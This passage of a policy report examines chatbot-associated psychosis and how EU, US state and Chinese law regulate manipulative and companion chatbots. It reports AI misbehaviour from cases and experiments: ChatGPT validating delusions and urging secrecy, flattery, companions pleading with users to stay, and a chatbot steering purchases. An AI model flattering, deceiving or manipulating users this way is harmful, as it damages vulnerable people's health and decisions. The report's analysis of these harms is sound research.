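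Other reports also involve factors besides the chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over three months that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports a case that coincided with drug-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes another case involving drugs, in which the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

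The best evidence that a chatbot can bring on psychosis in a healthy person is a case from Denmark. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he became convinced that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT endorsed these ideas and urged him not to share them with people who would not understand. He entered hospital in a manic state, recovered within months and later found a full-time job. He is certain the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrist agrees. But he was also finishing a thesis while both his parents were seriously ill and another relative was dying.

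*Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, a 2026 review in The Lancet Psychiatry by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, proposes a sequence that fits this case well. A person starts with practical tasks, comes to trust the chatbot and moves on to personal or philosophical questions. The chatbot's replies then build on the person's ideas until both the ideas and the replies have lost touch with reality. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that an early version of the review drew on 17 cases, and quotes Morrin describing the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one". Those cases came from the media, so they can suggest how a delusion develops but not how often this happens.

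### Other explanations

Ill people may turn to chatbots because they are ill. Someone becoming manic sleeps little, has a rush of ideas and wants to talk at three in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. People in distress also seek out chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50% of respondents had used them for their mental health. Heavy use before a breakdown could therefore be an early symptom. The Danish student's case is some evidence against this, because he began confiding in ChatGPT about a month before his family noticed a change in him. But the first signs of mania are easy to miss, so he may already have been ill.

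People with delusions have also long drawn on the technology of their day, believing, for example, that the radio or television was sending them messages. The 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use may be a modern equivalent. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that some reported cases may reflect only this, and that the news coverage could be a moral panic. But unlike a television, a chatbot replies to the patient, and the logs of Ms A and the 19 users discussed earlier contain replies that supported and developed their delusions. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that every version of ChatGPT tested in one study gave some inappropriate replies to psychotic messages. So even if a patient would have had delusions anyway, the chatbot may have made them stronger or more elaborate.

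Press coverage can make the harms look more common than they are, because journalists look for striking stories and seldom write about people who talk to ChatGPT every night and stay well. But hospitals also miss cases, which has the opposite effect. The Danish student told the emergency department that some of his ideas had come from conversations with ChatGPT, and nobody followed this up. His doctors learned how much those conversations mattered only months later, after he had read a newspaper article about such delusions and contacted the journalist.

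Finally, psychosis is common enough that many cases will follow chatbot use by chance. International studies have found that about 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have one each year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it shortly beforehand, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. We would therefore expect a few dozen published cases whether or not chatbots cause psychosis.

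*The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Neither claim is proven, but the evidence that chatbots make it worse is stronger. They probably worsen some existing delusions, given the contents of the logs, the experiments on flattery, and the judgement of clinicians who knew the patients. Chatbots may also cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, but the evidence for this is a handful of cases, nearly all with another plausible cause.

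### How researchers could find out

A chatbot *triggers* an illness if the person would not otherwise have become ill, at least not then. It *worsens* one if the person would have been ill anyway, but less severely. If the illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot, the person's use of it was a coincidence.

To tell whether chatbots trigger psychosis, worsen it or only coincide with it, researchers need to start before people fall ill. They could recruit a large group, including many people at high risk of psychosis, collect their chat logs with permission, and record their symptoms, sleep and drug use every few weeks. If chatbots trigger psychosis, intensive use should come before the first symptoms, and new cases should be more common among intensive users than among similar people who use chatbots little. If chatbots only worsen it, new cases should be equally common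 in both groups, but people who already have symptoms should get worse after conversations that validate their delusions. If neither pattern appears, coincidence becomes the best explanation. Bergson and colleagues also call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

Intensive users may still differ from others in ways that nobody has measured, and only random assignment can account for those differences. To do this ethically, a company could give a safer version of its chatbot to a random selection of users and compare their health with that of people who keep the standard one. The trial would need about 1.7 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in first episodes from 25 to 30 per 100,000. Only the companies have that many users, and they would need access to medical records, with the users' consent.

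It would be much easier to test whether chatbots worsen an existing psychotic disorder. Relapse is common among people who have one, so a trial with hundreds or a few thousand patients could be enough. Their doctors could randomly assign some to a safer chatbot, or to help limiting their chatbot use, and give the rest their usual care.

### Chatbots designed as treatment

Several randomised trials of chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety have found that symptoms improved. Some of these chatbots do not generate their own text. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) explains that the original kind follows a decision tree and fixed rules, which leaves little room for it to elaborate on a delusion. Woebot, an early example, teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) assigned 70 students to use either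 Woebot or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen significantly more in the Woebot group.

A newer trial tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College that does write its own replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot.

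These results show that talking to a chatbot can help people with common mental health problems, but they probably overstate how much. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so a comparison with them cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention and hope. Therabot was also a specialised system whose conversations the research team monitored, and the trial excluded people with active psychosis or mania. It therefore does not show that a general chatbot is safe for someone with schizophrenia to use unsupervised. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials so far and wants chatbots to face the same standards as other treatments.

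Most people who discuss their troubles with a chatbot use an ordinary one, and nobody has measured how much this helps them. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel makes this point in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026), adding that most people who could benefit from mental health care do not receive it and that a free chatbot carries no stigma. If ordinary chatbots relieve mild distress in millions of people and worsen psychosis in thousands, the studies of hospital records will find mainly the harm, because people who feel better have no reason to go to hospital.

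## What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a short list of AI practices. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the EU's executive interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

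### The ban on manipulation

A company breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It places an AI system on the market, puts one into service or uses one.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
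4. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition covers both developers and deployers, so a bank and the company that built its chatbot could each be in breach.

A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, such as by flashing an image in a video too briefly for viewers to notice. A chatbot that only writes text can do little of this. But the Commission also lists misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. The shopping chatbot described earlier did something similar when it made the unsponsored books sound dull.

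The European Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, though the wording suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. A system can therefore breach the ban without any human intending it to, for instance if it learned manipulation from its training data or because manipulation earned it good ratings in human feedback training. This reading largely avoids the problem of intent discussed at the start, but manipulation does not count if it is "merely incidental" and the developer has taken appropriate precautions.

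Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. Here too the Commission does not require intent, so its definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of deception. It makes some allowance for facts that an AI system invents, which it regards as a known limitation of the technology. A developer is more likely to benefit from this allowance if it has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline would therefore probably escape the ban, but one that a company offers as an election guide might not.

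The guidelines' account of material distortion draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that directive, a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to change a consumer's decision. Even accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way. Under Recital 29, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, the company need not have intended to cause significant harm.

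Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. This test could miss a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved badly only with a few susceptible users. The Commission therefore allows regulators to consider specific individuals instead, particularly where the manipulation is personalised.

The fourth condition depends on what the person would have done without the technique. Experiments can show this for a group. In the book study, the chatbot told to promote sponsored books changed the choices of roughly 39 in every 100 readers, but nobody can say which ones. That uncertainty should matter less to a regulator, who needs to show only that an effect is likely, than to a victim who wants compensation and has to rely on other laws, such as those on product liability.

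Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify. The number of victims matters, but the effect on each person must still be material. A company that tricks a million customers out of €5 each might therefore escape this ban, even though it would probably break consumer law.

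Manipulation that helps people also falls outside the ban. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Users feel some temporary discomfort, but the benefit to their health outweighs it. The chatbot may do process harm, but the ban applies only if there is also outcome harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

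Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". A regulator must still show material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but does not have to identify a manipulative technique or prove that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission reasons that these people already find it harder to make such decisions or protect themselves.

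Age covers everyone under 18 and older people, some of whom have reduced cognitive capacity. Disability covers long-term physical and mental impairments. The third category includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and can include people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. The European Commission's examples include a toy that praises children for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

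Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can experience it. A company that exploits lonely adults could still breach Article 5(1)(a), but a regulator would have to show that the company used a manipulative technique and that this impaired their decisions. This is a problem for regulating companion chatbots, since many people use them for company.

### Penalties and enforcement

Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the Act's heaviest penalties, and the Commission concludes that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly. The power to impose them took effect on 2 August 2025, also the deadline for member states to designate their enforcement authorities. These authorities can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

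*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's detailed legal analysis of the two bans, illustrates them with hypothetical toys and chatbots from the guidelines, not with enforcement decisions. How regulators would treat a real chatbot is therefore largely unsettled.

### Three test cases

The table applies the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) to three chatbots. The first belongs to a bank and falsely tells customers that a risky investment offer ends tonight. The second is a companion that pleads with an adult user not to leave. The third is a general assistant that flatters everyone, which confirms one user's delusion.

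| Condition | False urgency | Pleading companion | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Met | Probably met | Disputed |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Met | Doubtful for a single goodbye | Possible, as an effect |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Probably met | Met, but the decision is minor | Hard to show |
| Significant harm | Depends on the loss | Not met by a single goodbye | Met in serious cases |

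In the first case, the false deadline is a deceptive technique, and the instructions to the chatbot show the bank's objective. Customers who believe the deadline have no time to compare the investment with others or ask anyone's advice, and some would probably not have bought it otherwise. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, a hidden goal roughly doubled the share of people who moved towards a harmful purchase. Whether a customer has a strong case then depends on the harm. Losing most of her £10,000 savings would be enough, but losing £50 would not. Whatever the loss, the bank would break the 2005 directive, which treats false claims of limited availability as unfair in all circumstances.

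A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay is using guilt to keep them. Users may see through this, but the ban also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. Distortion and harm are harder to prove. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed less than half a minute longer when the chatbot claimed to need them than when it gave a neutral farewell, which is too little to count as significant harm.

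The case becomes stronger if the pleading is part of a pattern. The European Commission's example of an unlawful companion uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Its lawful example has a human-like design that makes it more engaging without manipulating users or causing unhealthy dependency. A companion that pleads every evening falls somewhere between the two. To classify it, a regulator would need evidence of how months of pleading affect people, which the trials so far do not provide. Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted only a month and linked warm chatbots to attachment but not to worse mental health.

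If the user is 13, a regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) instead. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. The harm would still have to be significant, but the Commission accepts a lower threshold for children.

Harm may be the easiest part to establish in the case of the flattering assistant. A user might, like Eugene Torres, come to believe he is living in a simulation and be told by the assistant to give up his medication. If he did so and ended up in hospital, the harm would clearly be serious. It is much less clear that the assistant used a prohibited technique, because it had no plan for him and wrote to him much as it writes to everyone.

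A regulator could argue that the assistant learned flattery from human feedback, one of the Commission's examples of unintended manipulation. Or it could point out that the assistant gave the man false information that had the effect of deceiving him. The company would reply that the flattery was incidental, that it had warned users about errors, and that he was already becoming ill. Recital 29 gives some support to the last argument, since it allows for causes outside the system that a company could not reasonably foresee or control.

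But companies can now foresee that some users will be delusional, even if they don't know which ones, and OpenAI has published an estimate of how many are. The closest example in the European Commission's guidelines is a well-being chatbot that leads people to exercise without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack as a result. The Commission would apply the ban even if the developer did not intend this harm, provided that the developer could expect some users to follow the advice and had not taken appropriate precautions.

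If regulators reason in the same way about flattery, much would depend on the developer's precautions. It would be hard to argue today that testing for sycophancy before release is an unreasonable demand, though OpenAI had no such test when it updated GPT-4o. However, this approach would turn a ban on manipulation into something closer to a general duty of care, which is hard to square with the Commission's call for a narrow interpretation. The third case is therefore the hardest. It can involve the worst harm, but the evidence is weakest on the two points that make the company responsible, the technique and its effect on the user's decisions.

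Article 5(1)(b) might apply if the user has a long-term condition such as schizophrenia. But someone in a first psychotic episode may not count as disabled, and an assistant that flatters everybody is not obviously exploiting anyone's disability. It would be easier to apply the ban to a chatbot that singled out susceptible users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

### Criticisms of the bans

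The Act does not define "manipulative", "deceptive", "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm". The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, criticises the lack of a definition of manipulation. The bans apply in every sector, although the Center claims that the rules cover only high-risk sectors such as healthcare and education. The Future of Privacy Forum finds some of the conditions "highly subjective", and doubts in particular that regulators can easily judge whether a technique has influenced how someone forms values and opinions.

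One defence of the Act is that a closed list of techniques would soon be out of date, since systems can learn new ones. Regulators can also draw on two decades of consumer law about material distortion, but they have much less to guide them on significant harm. The judgments the Commission cites as a guide to significant harm, including one about cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, concern protected nature sites.

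Much manipulation falls below the harm threshold. The Commission answers that other laws still apply, including the 2005 directive, which has no such threshold. Those laws deal well with the bank's false deadline but less well with a chatbot that pressures someone out of a moral conviction, because that person may have suffered no significant harm and made no commercial decision.

*Recital 29* expressly includes harms that build up over time, as can happen in a delusional spiral. The European Commission notes that psychological harm may not be apparent at first. Even short-lived effects can be significant if they happen often. But a regulator would probably need months of conversations from the same users to prove such harm. Researchers have obtained logs like these from only a few dozen people, most of whom volunteered because a chatbot had hurt them.

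The Future of Privacy Forum treats the causal link as an additional condition, but the link need only be plausible, and a regulator can act before anyone suffers harm. Controlled experiments on a product could therefore be enough to establish the link, even if no individual could prove that the chatbot had caused their illness. The guidelines add that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion, but leave open whether it would count for or against the company.

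### Disclosure and the code of practice

Article 50 of the Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. Users must receive this information no later than their first interaction. The duty has applied since August 2026.

AI disclosure protects people from chatbots that pose as humans, for example by imitating a relative's voice to ask for money. It probably does little against the other harms described so far, including flattery, as Cheng and colleagues' labelling experiment suggested. Many of the users in the delusion transcripts discussed whether the chatbot was sentient, so they probably already knew it was a machine. The European Commission accepts that manipulation can work despite disclosure, and that Article 5 may still apply in such cases.

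Another part of the Act deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

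Unlike Article 5, the code requires developers to look for the risk before releasing a model and decide whether it is acceptable. The experiments at Google DeepMind show one way a developer could measure that risk. But the code is mainly about strategic influence on large populations or important decision-makers, which fits a political persuasion campaign better than an assistant that gradually confirms one person's delusion.

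### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would regulate more of the everyday design of apps and websites. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they adopt it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread breaches.

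Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, even if they cause no significant harm. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes a blacklist of ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An AI companion that keeps asking a user to stay after she has said goodbye looks much like a case of such repeated attempts, although regulators would have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as part of an interface.

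Technology companies opposed the law before the Commission had drafted it. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told a public consultation that existing EU law already dealt with these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. But she points out that such designs have spread anyway, because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Existing law also leaves a gap, since the EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, while Article 10 would apply to any business with an online interface.

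The proposal would also clarify two concepts that matter for companion chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A plea that keeps someone chatting could then be unfair even if the user buys nothing. Vulnerability could also result from personal circumstances, as well as from characteristics such as age or disability, but only if those circumstances were serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement might therefore qualify where ordinary loneliness did not.

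Article 17 deals with addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling and what Domínguez de Olazábal calls "certain AI interactions". According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report about a leaked draft, these include AI systems that prolong use by simulating a relationship. In most cases, companies would have to let users turn such features off.

Domínguez de Olazábal argues that this leaves too much to users. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choices so tiresome that people blamed the law. She also warns that companies could cite the off switch to defend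 designs that are manipulative in any case.

The evidence on attachment gives her argument some support. The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to like their chatbot less but want it more might welcome an off switch. However, they would have to find it and leave it off when they most wanted company. The switch would help even less with people who enjoy being flattered, or who believe the chatbot has revealed something important to them. A default setting would reach more of these people, though they could still change it.

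Another criticism is that the proposal omits a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included this ban. The proposal's narrower rule bars traders from using profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors, and from using sensitive data to target anyone.

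The proposal also covers AI agents, which do tasks for people, such as shopping. In August 2025, MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* reported legal scholar Christoph Busch's warning that consumers could be left vulnerable unless the law explicitly covered agents. The Commission has now included them, but Sibony and colleagues still question whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when an agent acts for them.

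Any law that protects human decisions is hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose a shop's website tricks a customer's agent into choosing an overpriced product. The customer loses money, but nobody has impaired her judgement, because she never saw the offer. If the agent's developer has secretly instructed it to favour certain shops, the manipulation happens earlier, when she trusts the agent to choose for her.

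### The proposed EU KIDS Act

In September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, a separate law on children's safety online. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would leave the rules on how companies check users' ages to the KIDS Act.

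The KIDS Act would protect children who use chatbots only if its final text covers the services they use. Rules for social media could cover a chatbot inside a social network but miss a separate companion app, where a child talks only to a machine. The ban in Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting children's vulnerabilities already applies to both.

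## Rules on companion chatbots in the United States and China

Twelve American states and the Chinese government have written rules specifically for companion chatbots. The European Union has so far dealt with them through general laws on AI and consumer protection.

### What the twelve state laws have in common

Companion chatbot laws are in force in New York, California and Hawaii. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the 12 laws mostly have similar requirements but differ in the details.

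All twelve rules require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system. Some require this notice only at the start of a conversation, while others require companies to repeat it or keep it on screen.

All twelve also require companies to have a crisis protocol for detecting when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring them to help such as a crisis line. Several laws extend this to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot should do if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. Other states could usefully copy this, since Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when it was given more of a long conversation as context.

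Every state except New York and Rhode Island included extra protection for minors. Companies generally must take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content and to stop the chatbot from offering points or rewards for staying or discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. They must also give parents some control over privacy and screen time. In most states these duties apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

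Several of the laws forbid companies from letting a chatbot pose as a licensed mental health professional. Colorado's law also covers other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers.

Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The difference matters because many of the worst conversations described earlier were with ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. Every state but Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes, so these laws usually wouldn't cover the bank's savings chatbot.

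### California's warnings and private lawsuits

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to *Companion chatbots*, the California Legislature's analysis of a later bill, the law bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The company must publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to AI.

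California's *SB 243* lets anyone injured by a violation sue for a court order to stop it, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the $1,000 minimum makes a claim worthwhile even for someone who has lost little or no money, and that damages for repeated violations could add up. But the injury has to result from the violation. A teenager who became dependent on a companion that never sent the reminders would need to show that the reminders would have made a difference, and there is little evidence that they do.

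The duties towards minors also apply only when the company "knows" a user is under 18, which gives it a reason not to ask users their age.

California has since added a much more demanding law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies must also assess the risks to children, show how they have tried to remove them, and undergo an independent audit. OpenAI supported the bill.

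### Washington's rule against posing as human

Washington State's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies must tell every user, adult or child, that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Several other states apply this last requirement only to minors.

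Washington's second rule makes the company responsible for the chatbot's messages as well as for the label. Without it, a company could put a correct label at the top of the screen while the chatbot's messages still presented it as a nurse called Anna who had just come off a night shift.

But the rule covers only claims to be human. A chatbot could comply while telling a user that it is an AI that has become conscious and loves him, which is closer to what happened in the delusion transcripts.

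The findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) recognise that conversations with companion chatbots "may influence user beliefs, feelings, and behaviors", and mention emotional dependency and the reinforcement of harmful ideas as particular risks for minors. However, Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists large exemptions, including general virtual assistants and certain business and gaming chatbots. The law's effect could depend on whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT counts as a general virtual assistant.

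Consumers can sue in Washington too, under the state's Consumer Protection Act. A court can order the company to change its conduct, award actual damages and legal fees, and in some cases triple the damages. Unlike California, Washington sets no minimum for damages (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026), so someone who confided in "Anna" for months but lost no money may have little to claim. Oregon also allows private lawsuits, but its law provides for fixed damages.

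### Connecticut's test of what a chatbot could do

Most states ask companies to take reasonable measures against harmful replies. Connecticut instead forbids them to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues say Connecticut's list of these interactions is longer than those of the other states. It includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

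California nearly adopted a similar test a year earlier. Its legislature passed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 (Mealey's, *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure*, 2025).

Connecticut's approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to wait until a child is hurt, or to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A company would have to test its product before offering it to children, and could not defend a dangerous product by pointing to its warnings.

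A large language model can write almost anything under some conditions. Even the best model in the replayed conversations sometimes failed to discourage self-harm, so such failures are foreseeable. A strict reading of Connecticut's law could therefore keep minors away from nearly every companion that generates its own text. That policy might be defensible, but it is different from making companions safer. It could also discourage companies from developing useful products for teenagers, such as a chatbot that teaches them to manage anxiety, unless the products fit one of the law's exceptions.

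### New York's ban on flattering minors

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. For example, a chatbot may not claim to be alive or to feel human emotions, suggest that it has a personal relationship with the child, make emotional appeals, encourage the child to keep their conversations secret, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy".

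The law covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in an ongoing way, including general assistants as well as companions. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other subjects.

Companies must also check that a user is not a minor before offering any of the listed features, which means checking adults as well. They can take a user's word about their age only if the user says they are under 18. Companies must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

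The bill does not define flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot ought to be able to tell a 15-year-old that a good essay is good. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and could adopt Bhattacharjee and colleagues' narrower definition of sycophancy. That definition would allow deserved praise, and regulators could test whether a chatbot's behaviour meets it.

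Another of the 12 features could cause more trouble. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This has some justification, because stored information about users can make chatbots more sycophantic. But if a girl wrote about suicide on Monday, the rule, read literally, would also stop the chatbot from taking that into account on Wednesday.

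The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. If a court counted each child as a separate violation, the penalties for a thousand children could reach $25 million.

California's SB 1119 relies more on assessments, audits and parental controls than New York's law does, Gluck told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A company could more easily know in advance whether it had complied with a duty to test its product than whether a given compliment was flattery. But an audit's value depends on the standard the auditors apply, and New York's law at least names the behaviour it is meant to stop.

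Neither law adds to the number of states with companion laws. *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two Virginia bills on companion chatbots and minors failed in 2026. A state commission has since studied the options in case legislators try again, its chief policy analyst told Hendrix.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify the age of every user. ABC News reported in October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either.

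### China's measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with four other government bodies. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these provide such interaction.

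Two of the bans directly concern the subject of this report, and both apply to users of any age. A service may not cater to people so excessively that they become addicted to it or emotionally dependent on it and their relationships with other people suffer. It also may not use emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests.

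Like Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, China's bans on manipulation and excessive flattery apply only when the influence leads to a harmful result. Unlike Article 5, the ban on manipulation does not require the harm to be significant, so it could cover a companion that pressures a user into buying virtual gifts he cannot afford, even if the sum is modest. The ban on excessive flattery would not seem to apply to a chatbot that convinces a man he has discovered a new branch of physics, if he is not dependent on it and still gets on with his family, even though it has misled him badly.

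The measures also regulate how a service treats its users:

- **Reminders.** The service must tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind anyone who has used it for two hours without a break how long they have been there. If someone shows signs of dependence, it must also display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from AI.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to stop, the service must stop at once and may not keep them talking. This rules out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. If a company closes a service, it must warn users in advance where it can.
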